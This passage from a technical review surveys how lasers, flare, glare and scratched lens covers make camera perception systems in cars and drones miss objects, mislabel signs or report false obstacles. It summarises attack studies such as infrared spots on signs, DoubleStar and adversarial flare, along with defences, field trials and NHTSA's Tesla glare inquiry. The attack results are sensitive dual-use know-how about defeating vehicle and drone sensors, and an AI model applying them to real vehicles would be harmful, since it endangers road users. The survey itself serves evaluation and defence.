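| Speed | Usable frames | Object hidden | False object created | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85% | 69% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92% | 66% | 52% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84% | 52% | 32% |

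The team attributes the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the lens. At 50 km/h, the false object appeared in 13 of 25 frames. If the 13 frames were consecutive, it lasted 0.43 seconds at 30 frames a second, about as long as a projected stop sign had to be shown for the Tesla in the 2020 phantom tests to detect it every time. With so few frames, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%, and the uncertainty is greater still because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

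Speed made less difference when the light was on the sign. Guo's team saw no clear effect between 10 and 30 km/h. In tests by Zimmer's team at 30 km/h, the classifier gave the chosen label in 98% of frames for lowering a speed limit, 90% for raising one and 84.5% for changing a stop sign. The stop-sign rate was 96.3% at 10 km/h. Sato's team drove at 5, 8 and 13 km/h and got success rates of at least 80.5% with its main camera. The lowest rates were for a stop sign, while the speed-limit sign was misclassified in at least 99% of frames.

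Kühr's team drove at no more than 10 km/h in an indoor car park. Over five runs and seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. The larger version of ConvNeXt was the hardest to fool, and its share ranged from 23% to 60% across runs. A single run with one network could therefore have made the method look weak or highly effective.

In the road tests by the teams of Guo, Sato, Zimmer and Kühr, the car carried a camera and the researchers ran recognition software on the video, but the car did not act on the labels. Guo's team notes that public driving software does not respond to traffic signs it reads on the road, which leaves open whether wrong labels would cause an accident. Liu's team came closer to testing this with a small robot that stops at stop signs. The team's attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, but a robot with a single camera has few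 of a commercial car's cross-checks.

Daylight also limits these attacks. Sato's team measured 982 lux in its daytime test, Zimmer's team measured about 1,000 lux, and Liu's brightest test was at 2,237 lux. All three are below the 4,000 lux that Man and colleagues recorded at dusk in their outdoor test. The readings depend on where the researchers held the meter, but much of the "daytime" evidence seems to come from rather dim conditions. In simulation, Zimmer's method caused a German stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign 76% of the time at 10 lux, 69% at 2,000 lux and only 15% at 4,000 lux. Sato's team does not expect its method to work in strong sunshine without a much more dangerous laser.

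GhostStripe needs short exposures because its stripes blur in longer ones, while the spinning display needs an exposure long enough for the bar to complete its pattern. Kühr's team therefore rules out bright daylight for the display and expects it to work at dawn or at night. Neither method is likely to work on a given camera at all hours, and randomly varying the exposure would make both less reliable.

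### Defences that make their own false positives

Sato's team tested its infrared spots against PatchCleanser, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. PatchCleanser covers one part of the image after another, runs the classifier on each version and certifies a label if the answers agree. The guarantee assumes that the classifier usually recognises an object with part of it hidden. This is true for many photographs, but a speed-limit sign with a covered digit can look like a sign for a different limit. If all the covered versions give the same wrong answer, PatchCleanser certifies it.

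With simulated spots, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 54% of the attacked images and 13% of the clean ones. The paper's overall figure of 33.5% is the average of the two, so it applies to a road where half of all signs are under attack. On a real road, the figure for clean images matters far more. All the errors on clean images were on speed-limit signs, for which the two classifiers had error rates of 21% and 29%. In one stop-sign test, the attack failed completely and the classifier was right every time without the defence, but with PatchCleanser 90% of the images received a certified wrong label.

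Liu's team used the same defence, PatchCleanser, to detect its printed pictures, with a much better result. The defence flagged 99.0% of them with the laser on and 3.8% with it off. The two results are compatible, because noticing that something is wrong with an image is easier than recovering the correct speed limit from it.

Sato's team also built a detector of its own, which looks for the false colour and fine grain of infrared laser light:

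| Images | Attacks caught | False alarms on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 96% | 2.7% |
| Night | 92% | 6.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the 96% daytime figure alongside the 6.7% nighttime figure. Each rate comes from 75 images, so 2.7% represents two false alarms, and the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Even a rate of 2.7% would mean one false alarm for every 37 clean images of a sign.

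Kühr's team tested its detector, which looks for a saturated area surrounded by more red and blue than green, on many more images. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images and caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the sign, the light and the size of the display. However, the clean images show a few signs filmed repeatedly with the LEDs off. Purple shop signs and coloured lamps at night would be a harder test, because they can produce the same mixture of colours without an attacker.

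## When flare and dazzle add detections and when they remove them, 2021–2026

A classifier has to choose a label even for a ruined picture, but an object detector can report nothing. Bright light could therefore make a detector report too many objects or too few. In most published tests, detectors reported fewer objects. They sometimes report extra objects under flare or laser light, but few researchers have counted them.

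### Why misses are the usual result

As in the L-HAWK tests, light can hide an object by corrupting any part of its image, but creating a false detection takes a lot of object-like detail.

*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) is one of the few papers that count both added and removed detections. It recorded the stripes that a flickering laser leaves in rolling-shutter cameras and overlaid them on video from two public collections. It ran two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the quicker but less accurate SSD, on the frames with and without stripes, and sorted the differences into hidden, misplaced and appeared objects.

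In one setting, Faster R-CNN lost 51% of the objects and SSD lost 82%. In the most severe setting, they lost 65% and 90%. Longer laser flashes hid more objects, but the number of false objects hardly changed, which suggests that light does not readily create them. Many narrow stripes also hid more objects than a few broad ones covering the same area, so the white-pixel count that dazzle researchers had long used would not have predicted the result.

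The comparison has two weaknesses. An object counts as "appeared" if the detector reported it only in the striped frame, even if it was a real object that the detector had missed without the stripes. The simulation also left out automatic exposure, which would have darkened the scene around the stripes.

Ordinary flare has similar effects. In *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them once software had removed it. *LightsOut* (2025) reports that better flare removal improved detection by YOLOv11, a 2024 detector, most where the flare had been, so newer detectors evidently still lose objects this way. In a 2026 test on vessels, glare raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

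For car cameras, *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlights and reflections from snow or ice as frequent sources of glare. *GLARE* (2022), a collection of traffic-sign pictures taken in strong sun, found that detectors did much worse when trained on an older American sign collection. Training on the glare pictures significantly improved their performance. Training cannot restore detail that saturation has erased, so part of the loss must come from signs that look unfamiliar.

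### Emergency-vehicle lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed cars fitted with the flashing lights used on police cars, ambulances and fire engines. They recorded through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four openly available detectors on the videos. In the Tesla footage, the detectors gave the filmed car a steady score above 0.9 while its lights were off. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD dipped below 0.4. SSD scored the car at 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and at 0.03 in another with them on.

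The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same frequency, which links the errors to the flashing. One cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, or about 18 frames on the dashboard camera the team used for this test.

The effect depended on the lights and on how dark it was. With a set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, its score was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Its score also fluctuated more in the dark. In a test with a phone camera 5 m from the car, its lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so flashing lights at night do not always cause a miss.

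Feldman and colleagues did not test the detectors that manufacturers use, and they say their findings may not explain how a Tesla behaves.

The team mentions that lowering the threshold would also admit more false positives, but it did not measure them. Its remedy, Caracetamol, adds a second detector, retrained on night pictures with artificial emergency lights, and merges its detections with those of the original. On YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, this raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20. Merging preserves every correct detection from the original detector, but it must also preserve every false one, and the second detector can add more. The team measured only how confident the detections were, so its results cannot show whether false positives increased.

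### Four possible causes of added detections

The best-documented cause of added detections is flare that looks like an object. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline*, for example, YOLOv5 reported lens reflections as a car and a traffic light. Traffic lights seem especially easy to imitate. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) observed in *DoubleStar* that lenses with anti-reflection coatings still produce a green spot when a strong white light shines in, on the opposite side of the picture's centre from the lamp. An oncoming headlight could therefore leave a small green spot in a dark part of a night scene, where a real traffic light might be. No one has measured how often a detector mistakes such a spot for a traffic light.

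An attacker can also use flare deliberately. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues in which a program searches for a position where a ready-made flare over a traffic sign changes the sign's label. The change produces a false positive for the new label and a miss for the real sign.

Automatic exposure is a weaker explanation for false detections. The flare-removal researchers who measured a thirteenfold cut in exposure also found that a strong lamp shifted the picture's brightness values towards black and narrowed their range. Lower contrast should mainly hide objects, although it could also make a dim object look like something else. In one *FlareX* example, a detector labelled bicycles as motorcycles until software removed the flare. Removing flare does not undo the shorter exposure, so the flare itself probably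 caused the error. Man and colleagues also created false signs with a camera whose automatic exposure did not work.

A bright streak might also split one object into several boxes. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. It keeps the highest-scoring one and discards any that overlap it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the limit is often about 0.5.

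Suppose a car is 200 pixels wide and a streak covers the middle 40. If the detector proposes a box for the whole car and one for each visible end, 80 pixels wide and equally tall, each end has an overlap of 0.4 with the whole and none with the other end. All three boxes survive non-maximum suppression if its threshold is above 0.4, and two of them are false positives. Such splitting is plausible, but none of the flare and dazzle studies counted these boxes. The closest evidence is the number of misplaced objects in *They See Me Rollin'*, which rose with exposure time. A split car could be counted in that group or among the objects that appeared.

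The last candidate is the tracker, a program that links boxes from successive frames into one moving object. It usually keeps an object briefly after the detector loses it, so it could also prolong a false one. *Flare7K* (2022), a dataset of artificial night-time flare, says that bright spots may lead a program to follow the flare instead of a flying object, but it cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it. Feldman's team tried three trackers with Faster R-CNN, and none of them filled the gaps that the flashing lights caused. A false object that flickered would probably drop out too, whereas a steady ghost would move smoothly as the camera moved, much like a real object.

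### Distances that a scratched lens changes

A system can label a real object correctly but put it in the wrong place. He's team studied this error using small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. When a headlight or bright reflection shines through a scratch, the light scatters into a streak. Programs that estimate distance from a single picture rely on outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the road, and a streak next to a car disturbs all three.

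The team added simulated streaks to 892 pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. It tested three programs that estimate a distance for every pixel (the first three in the table) and three that draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. A search program chose scratches that made a car seem closer or farther away, and the team compared them with scratches in random positions. These are the changes in estimated distance at night:

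| Program | Random scratches | Chosen to seem closer | Chosen to seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |
| FCOS3D | +1.3% | −1.7% | +6.5% |
| PGD | +0.8% | −1.9% | +6.2% |
| OVM3D | −0.4% | −7.5% | +8.5% |

The random scratches are the closest thing here to ordinary wear. Their figures are averages in which opposite shifts partly cancel, so a single scratch could have a larger effect than the table shows. The chosen scratches were less effective on new scenes and vehicles, keeping between 24% and 92% of their effect for the first three programs.

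Errors in the estimated distance also appeared with real scratches on acrylic and glass covers. The error was largest when an approaching car was about 20 m away. In the strongest case, the estimate rose from about 20 m to about 26 m. With the car's lights off, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by only +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, so the lights caused the error. Two cameras with clean covers differed by up to 5.7% at night, so shifts up to that size mean little.

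Whether a wrong distance counts as a false positive depends on the scoring rule. A shift of 8.5%, the largest for a box-drawing program in the table, moves the box for a car 20 m away by 1.7 m. A benchmark that requires the box to be within 1 m of the car would record one false positive and one miss, while one with a 2 m limit would record a correct detection.

He and colleagues also report that a program lost the car altogether 6% to 8% of the time by day and less than 1% at night. These figures are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary scratches, because the search penalised any scratch that made the car disappear. The scoring also covered only the chosen car, so it did not count extra boxes elsewhere in the picture.

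### Obstacles that need no label

Stereo cameras can report a false obstacle even if the light resembles no object. They take two pictures from slightly different positions and look for the same feature in both. The distance follows from how far the feature moves between the pictures:

distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses / shift between the pictures

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a shift of 12 pixels between the left and right pictures means a distance of 10 m, and a shift of 120 pixels means 1 m. If the software matches a bright spot in the left picture with a different one in the right, it calculates a distance to something that does not exist.

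The DoubleStar attack created false obstacles with projected light, using either the glare itself or the green spots it produced inside the lens. It worked on two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone, from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. The false obstacles appeared to be between 0.5 and 16 m away, and they made the drone stop or drift. The pilot could not fly on because the drone's obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot's commands.

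A team led by He found a similar error without a projector, after scratching one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera and leaving the other clean. Where the resulting streak fell, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m ahead, although the real surface was 21 m away. By the formula, the wrong match must have made the shift about ten times too large.

Stray light can create a false obstacle much more easily than a false stop sign, because a stereo camera needs only two features that seem to match, whereas the Mobileye device reported nothing without a sign's outline.

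### What the studies counted

Papers on detectors often report average precision, a single number that combines misses and false positives. To calculate it, a program sorts the detections by confidence, lowers the threshold step by step, and records the precision and the share of real objects found at each step. The average precision is the area under the resulting curve.

A fall in average precision under flare does not show whether the detector missed more objects or produced more false positives, and average precision can stay the same when false positives increase. Suppose a set of pictures contains 10 cars. A detector that finds 7 with no false positives has an average precision of 0.70. One that finds all 10 but gives four false positives higher scores than any real car has 0.71. If those four scored lower than every real car, average precision would be 1, and it would still be 1 with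 a thousand such false positives.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation method of laser jamming effect based on deep learning*, trained YOLOv5 to find the dazzle itself and grade its severity. They collected 3,020 pictures by shining a laser pointer into a built-in camera, and sorted the damage into four grades by area and appearance. All four sizes of YOLOv5 reached an average precision of about 90%. On the 604 test pictures, YOLOv5 had a recognition accuracy of 0.85, against 0.80 for YOLOv4 and 0.76 for YOLOv3.

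A program like this could warn an operator that a camera's reports are unreliable. But every picture in the collection contained laser light, so the test cannot measure how often the program would mistake the sun or a headlight for dazzle. The grading rule also seems wrong. It gives the worst grade only if the dazzled picture keeps more than 90% of the information in the clean one, although a white area contains almost none.

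Attack papers can define success in a way that excludes false positives. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023), which places a transparent display in front of a camera, counts any wrong label as a success against a classifier but only a missed sign as a success against a detector. If the detector found the real sign and also reported a false one beside it, the attack would count as a failure.

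| Study | What the researchers measured | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| *They See Me Rollin'* | Hidden, misplaced and appeared objects | Counted against the clean frame |
| *DoubleStar* | False obstacles and their distance | Every success is one |
| Feldman and colleagues | Confidence, share of frames with the car found | Not counted |
| He and colleagues | Distance errors, lost cars | Not counted |
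| *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* | Attack success | Only as wrong labels from the classifier |
| Fan and colleagues | Average precision, recognition accuracy | Not given separately |
| *FlareX* | Example pictures | One example of a wrong label, no rate |

### Is moderate light the worst case?

False positives may become more common as the light gets stronger, peak at some moderate level and then fall as the picture turns white. Without added light, a detector makes only its usual errors. At moderate levels, ghosts and streaks appear while much of the scene remains visible. A completely white picture contains no shapes to mistake for objects. None of the studies above measured false detections over this whole range, so this remains a hypothesis.

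Simple arithmetic supports it for a camera that reports every pixel above a threshold, as in Pavlov and Rezunkov's calculation. The share of empty pixels above the threshold rises steadily with the interference. But a practical system merges neighbouring bright pixels into one report. In a row of n pixels, each bright with probability p and independent of the others, a new report starts wherever a bright pixel follows a dark one. The expected number of reports is then p + (n − 1) × p × (1 − p). For a row of 128 pixels, the width of their sensor, this gives:

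| Share of pixels above the threshold | Bright pixels | Separate reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 16.7% | 21 | 18 |
| 50% | 64 | 32 |
| 99.3% | 127 | 1.9 |

Pavlov and Rezunkov calculated the first, second and last shares for their hydrogen fluoride laser. In a full image, pixels also merge with those above and below, so the number of reports would still rise and then fall, but it would peak at a lower share.

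The evidence for neural networks is thinner. He's team moved the light to different angles around a stationary car. At night, a light 15° off the camera's axis shifted the estimated distance by 16.9%. With headlights shining straight into the camera, the program lost the car in every frame with the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames with the clean one, which He's team attributes to the light saturating the area around the car. With high beams, it lost the car in every frame with either cover. These results fit the idea that moderate light distorts detections and strong light removes them, but the test varied the light's angle instead of its power, and it followed one car instead of counting extra detections.

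Other results show no peak. When He's team made the simulated streak four times as bright, the distance error grew from 10.4% to 13.3%. In *They See Me Rollin'*, the number of appeared objects stayed about the same as the flashes lengthened. In Man and colleagues' road test, the attack failed at noon and did slightly better at dusk than at night, but this apparent peak is in changed labels, not added objects.

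The fall in detections at full saturation could also happen only in software that can report finding nothing. A classifier or matching program that always gives an answer may produce at least as many false positives under the strongest light as under moderate light.

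## Field trials and real incidents, 2018–2026

Outside the laboratory, people have aimed lasers at cameras on cable cars, drones and buildings, and drivers have driven into sun glare at full speed. Almost every account describes a camera that lost its view of the scene. Nobody appears to have published a count of false positives from any of these cases. The cases still help in judging the laboratory results, because they show what happens to light when it crosses open air to a moving lens.

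### Cameras in a cable car

In October 2018 SET-249, a NATO research group that studies laser threats, mounted cameras in a cable car at a German military test site and dazzled them along the slanting path from the base station. Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues (2019), in *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios*, compared a camera inside a used aircraft canopy with one outside it. The canopy changed the dazzle pattern substantially. This fits the later finding by He's team that scratches on lens covers scattered headlights into streaks. A camera behind a worn canopy or windscreen can record stray light far from the laser spot, which could add false detections. The campaign measured the dazzle patterns but not their effect on recognition software.

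The group also dazzled ordinary CMOS cameras and one with a fisheye lens, the very wide-angle type common on small drones. The white area grew with irradiance, and the group called dazzling effective at a few µW/cm². Going by the sensors that Wang and colleagues measured, 3 µW/cm² would saturate about 2,000 pixels, or one two-thousandth of the frame, so "effective" cannot mean that the whole picture turned white. A patch of that size does more harm with a fisheye lens, because each pixel covers a wider angle and the patch hides more of the view. The lens also covers nearly every direction, so a laser is seldom outside the picture.

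The British defence laboratory Dstl used the trial to test a laser event recorder, which detects laser light and works out its wavelength, irradiance, pulse rate and direction. After most real incidents, nobody knows how much light reached the lens. A recorder beside the camera would let investigators match each false positive to the light arriving at that moment.

### How irradiance falls with distance

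A laser beam widens as it travels. Its divergence is the angle at which it widens, and a divergence of one milliradian adds a millimetre of width for every metre. The air also absorbs and scatters some of the light. The power that remains falls exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the visibility. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Performance of Laser Device for Attacking Miniature UAVs*, use a formula that for green light comes to about 3.91 divided by the visibility. With both effects, the irradiance at distance L is:

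irradiance = P × e^(−3.91 × L / V) / (π/4 × (w + θ × L)²)

P is the laser's power, V the visibility, w the width of the beam where it leaves the laser and θ the beam's divergence. The formula treats the beam as evenly bright across its width. The 3.91 comes from the usual definition of visibility as the distance at which about 2% of an object's contrast is left, since e^(−3.91) is about 0.02.

Take a green beam of 1 W that starts 1 cm wide and has a divergence of one milliradian:

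| Distance | Beam width | No air | Visibility 15 km | Fog, visibility 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 11 cm | 10,500 µW/cm² | 10,300 µW/cm² | 7,100 µW/cm² |
| 1 km | 1.01 m | 125 µW/cm² | 96 µW/cm² | 2.5 µW/cm² |
| 3 km | 3.01 m | 14 µW/cm² | 6.4 µW/cm² | 0.0001 µW/cm² |

In clear weather, beam spreading causes nearly all of the loss. Between 100 m and 1 km, spreading reduces the irradiance 84-fold, and the air removes only a fifth of the remaining light. Fog lets through 2% of the light over 1 km and less than a hundred-thousandth over 3 km, so no reasonable increase in power makes up for it. An indoor experiment over a few metres does not reproduce these losses.

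The diameter of the white patch in the image scales with the cube root of the irradiance, so the patch shrinks more slowly than the irradiance falls. Without haze, increasing the distance from 100 m to 1 km makes the patch about 4.4 times narrower in the image. But each degree of the image then covers ten times as many metres of the scene, so the patch hides a strip around the laser that is more than twice as wide. A camera approaching the laser therefore sees more of what is beside it, even though the light is getting stronger.

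Turbulence also widens the beam and makes it flicker, because pockets of warmer and cooler air bend the light. By the formula that Wu and colleagues use, night-time turbulence produces a spread of about 9 mm after 1 km for green light. This spread combines with the beam's own radius as the square root of the sum of the squares, so it barely affects the example beam, whose radius at that distance is half a metre. A beam focused to a radius of 1 cm would lose more than a third of its irradiance.

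The flicker may matter more for false positives. A steady ghost passes a filter that requires several matching frames. Outdoors, though, the irradiance at the lens fluctuates, so a false detection that depends on a certain brightness may come and go, and the filter may remove it.

### Drones in flight

Wu's team, at a test institute of the Chinese arms maker NORINCO, flew a small commercial drone towards laser weapons at 10 m/s with its camera pointing at them. The team counted a success when the camera produced no normal picture for at least three seconds. One laser succeeded at 600 m, and the camera did not recover after the laser stopped. Another succeeded at about 1.2 km, but the picture basically returned to normal afterwards, so only the second result is dazzle. The trial used no recognition software, and its criterion excluded pictures that were damaged but still usable, in which false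 detections would be most likely.

The team's explanation of these results relies on a faulty calculation. The team calculates that the camera received 13.5 times its full-well capacity at 600 m and 2.9 times at 1.2 km, and infers that the larger ratio destroys a sensor while the smaller one dazzles it. These figures can be reproduced only by dividing the light by the combined capacity of all 20 million pixels, as if the lens spread the beam evenly instead of focusing it. The formula also divides by the square of the distance, although the irradiance at the drone already accounts for distance.

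The team gives an irradiance of more than 800 W/cm² at a drone 1.2 km away. A lens that concentrated that light only a hundredfold would put over 80 kW/cm² on the sensor, which is within the range that Ritt gives for damage. The camera survived, so it must have received far less. Part of the beam probably missed the lens. The calculation also assumes that the sensor converts half of the photons, but silicon responds poorly at the laser's wavelength of 1,080 nm. The measured distances are real observations, but only of particular lasers and one type of camera, so they offer no basis for predicting how another camera would respond.

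*Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras and collision avoidance* (Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which the Belgian Royal Military Academy dazzled commercial drones in the laboratory and in the field, as part of a four-year project on what lasers do to cameras. The field scenarios were surveillance, attack and obstacle avoidance. The researchers mounted a green laser on a hand-held weapon frame or on a tripod that a person turned by hand to follow the drone. Such light can make a collision-avoidance system overlook a real obstacle. It can also make the system report a false one and stop the drone, as projected light did in the DoubleStar experiments. In summarising their first results, Goyvaerts and colleagues mention potential vulnerabilities but do not count either error.

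A large difference between these trials and bench tests is that a person has to track the drone by hand. If the example beam stays still, a drone crossing it at 10 m/s, 1 km away, leaves it after a tenth of a second, or three frames at 30 frames a second. At 100 m the beam is narrower, and the drone leaves it in about a hundredth of a second, less than the time between two frames. A drone flying straight at the laser, as in Wu's test, is much easier to follow.

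People in the field also don't know how the other side's camera is set. The exposure time alone can change the saturation threshold a hundredfold. The lens on Wu's drone could vary its aperture from f/2.8 to f/11, and at f/11 it admits about a fifteenth as much light as at f/2.8. Both settings normally change with the daylight, and Sato's team ran its outdoor daytime tests of infrared spots in fairly dim light. A success rate from a camera with fixed settings therefore describes only one point in a wide range of possible settings.

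### The NUBURU trial

In July 2026, NUBURU, an American company that sells laser dazzlers, announced results from a trial in Italy. Its engineers and those of Tekne, an Italian vehicle maker, dazzled the cameras of two types of drone inside a Tekne building, at distances of up to about 100 m. They used continuous and pulsed light at 0.1 to 0.5 mW/cm² and made some comparisons above the legal exposure limits. The company reports "complete suppression" of the drones' cameras in the tested configurations.

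In the most striking test, a drone was supposed to detect and track a person, who came within about 20 m of it undetected. NUBURU does not report how many times the team ran the test, whether software or a human pilot was looking for the person, or how close the person could have come with the laser off. Without that last figure, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the laser. The result is a missed detection, and the company does not say whether the drone also reported people where there were none.

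The claim of complete suppression also goes further than earlier measurements suggest. If the white area grows with the two-thirds power of irradiance, the sensors Wang and colleagues tested would have about 20,000 to 60,000 white pixels at these levels, or 0.5% to 1.5% of the frame. Filling the frame took at least 24 times as much light as NUBURU's upper figure. The drones' cameras may have used longer exposures inside the building, and their lenses may have scattered more light. "Suppression" may also mean that the drone could no longer do its task, which can happen long before the whole picture is white.

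NUBURU has a commercial interest in the result. Semicon Leaders Asia's *NUBURU Secures Initial Counter-Drone Deployment in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reported in April that NUBURU's Italian subsidiary Lyocon had already won a first order for a portable dazzler from a government-owned electronics organisation in the Asia-Pacific region. NUBURU was also trying to buy 70% of Tekne at the time of the trial. The company warns in its announcement that the results come from controlled conditions and do not represent performance in any particular customer's environment, but it believes the data can support calculations for distances of a kilometre and more. Beam spread can be calculated that far, but a trial in a 100 m hall cannot show the effects of weather or how well an operator would keep the beam on a distant drone.

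### Chile, Novorossiysk and security cameras

During protests in Chile in 2019, a crowd aimed dozens of laser pointers at a drone and brought it down, according to the news site The War Zone. Trevithick and Rogoway (2024), in *Laser Dazzlers For Defending Tanks Against Marauding Drones Are An Untapped Countermeasure*, conclude from the episode that ordinary pointers can disrupt small drones, at least at very close range. They add that many commercial drones use optical or infrared sensors to hold position and stay stable, so light can affect the flight as well as the video. Built-in fail-safes usually send a drone back to its operator or another known place.

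The drone may have descended because its pilot lost the picture, its position sensors lost track of the ground, or its software mistook the light for an obstacle. Only the last would be a false positive, and telling them apart would require the drone's flight log. Beams from dozens of people reach a camera from many directions and leave many separate white patches, which none of the single-laser experiments reproduced.

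The best-documented use of dazzlers in war so far failed to stop the attack. On the night of 22–23 May 2026, a Ukrainian attack drone flew low across the fog towards a Russian warship in the port of Novorossiysk. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* describes a 40-second video in which tracer fire and bright blue beams sweep towards the drone, but the drone still hits its target. Ukrainian accounts disagree about which ship it struck.

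Laser Wars gives several probable reasons for the failure. The drone's video looks like black-and-white footage from a thermal camera, whose detector does not respond to visible light. Dazzling such a camera takes infrared light in the camera's waveband, like that of the carbon dioxide laser Zheng and colleagues used. Drones of this make also navigate mainly by satellite signals and inertial sensors, which track the drone's own motion, so the drone could have flown to the moored ship's stored coordinates without using a camera. The fog weakened the beams, and the drone's speed left the crew little time to aim.

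Even if the drone had used a visible-light camera, the defenders might still have failed, because a laser on or near the ship can act as a beacon, which missile designers know as the home-on-jam problem. There is no sign that the drone's software produced a false detection, but the video could hardly reveal one because it shows the drone's path and not the software's output.

Security cameras are the easiest targets to reach. In *Why You Should Never Point A Laser Pointer At A Security Camera*, published on the technology site Engadget in October 2026, Valero de Urquia writes that older cameras are more easily damaged and that permanent damage would take a laser of illegal strength. Saturating a camera's sensor takes far less light than damaging it, so a legal pointer can still dazzle a camera. Intruder-detection software could then miss an intruder or raise a false alarm over a streak of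 light.

There appears to be no published measurement of how lasers affect number-plate readers. Even if misreadings were frequent, they could rarely match a wanted plate. Suppose glare gives a reader a 5% chance of misreading each of a plate's seven characters, independently. It would then misread about 30% of plates. If the police are looking for 1,000 plates out of 10 million possible ones and the misreadings are random, one misread plate in 10,000 would match a wanted one by chance. The system would give a false alert for about 3 cars in 100,000. A reader that discards uncertain characters would give fewer false alerts.

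None of the accounts in this table includes a count of false positives. The last column lists what there would have been to count.

| Case | What people measured or reported | Possible false positive |
|---|---|---|
| SET-249 cable car | White area, effect of the canopy | None without recognition software |
| Wu and colleagues | Distance at which the picture failed | None without recognition software |
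| Goyvaerts and colleagues | Effects on cameras and collision avoidance | An obstacle that was not there |
| NUBURU | Saturation, approach distance of a person | A person reported in an empty place |
| Chile | A drone came down | A false obstacle |
| Novorossiysk | A drone hit a ship | A false ship, if the drone was using its camera |
| Security cameras | Risk of damage | An alarm without an intruder |

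### Sun glare and Tesla's driver assistance

The largest public investigation of glare and recognition software concerns natural light. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The agency had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

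Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. The company began removing radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In the further crashes that Tesla's answers brought to light, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures are misses, which most flare experiments also produced. By then the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of them.

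NHTSA therefore upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). It focuses on whether the software can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

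Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not give an error rate, because nobody has counted how often these cars drove through glare without trouble. NHTSA says that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused under-reporting. An inquiry that starts from crashes is also likely to find mostly missed detections, because a car that brakes for a reflection and then drives on leaves no crash report.

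In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two versions of its software that detects poor visibility. A false positive here is presumably a warning of bad visibility when the cameras see well. NHTSA also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses, as a higher threshold usually does. It also asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

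NHTSA also asked Tesla for test results on "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If the term means that the software reads the sensor's raw values, it could avoid the compression step that makes a ghost look solid, but it could not recover anything from saturated pixels. NHTSA also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it could use to convert counts of needless braking into rates per mile.

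Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the requests, including the one on needless braking, from 12 August to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency had not announced a recall or a conclusion by October, when Digital Trends described the inquiry after another crash. A Tesla had driven into a closed section of a Californian freeway, past flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights affected its cameras. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the false-positive counts may never become public.

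NHTSA investigated needless braking in a separate inquiry, opened in February 2022 and since closed. The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* says that complaints rose quickly from November 2021 and that drivers typically described sudden slowing on faster roads in sunny conditions. Sunshine could be a cause, since it produces flare and hard shadows, but people also do much of their driving in fine weather. Showing that the sun caused the false detections would require comparing needless slowdowns per mile in sunshine and under cloud, for the same cars on the same roads.

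## Protective optics, image repair and cross-checks

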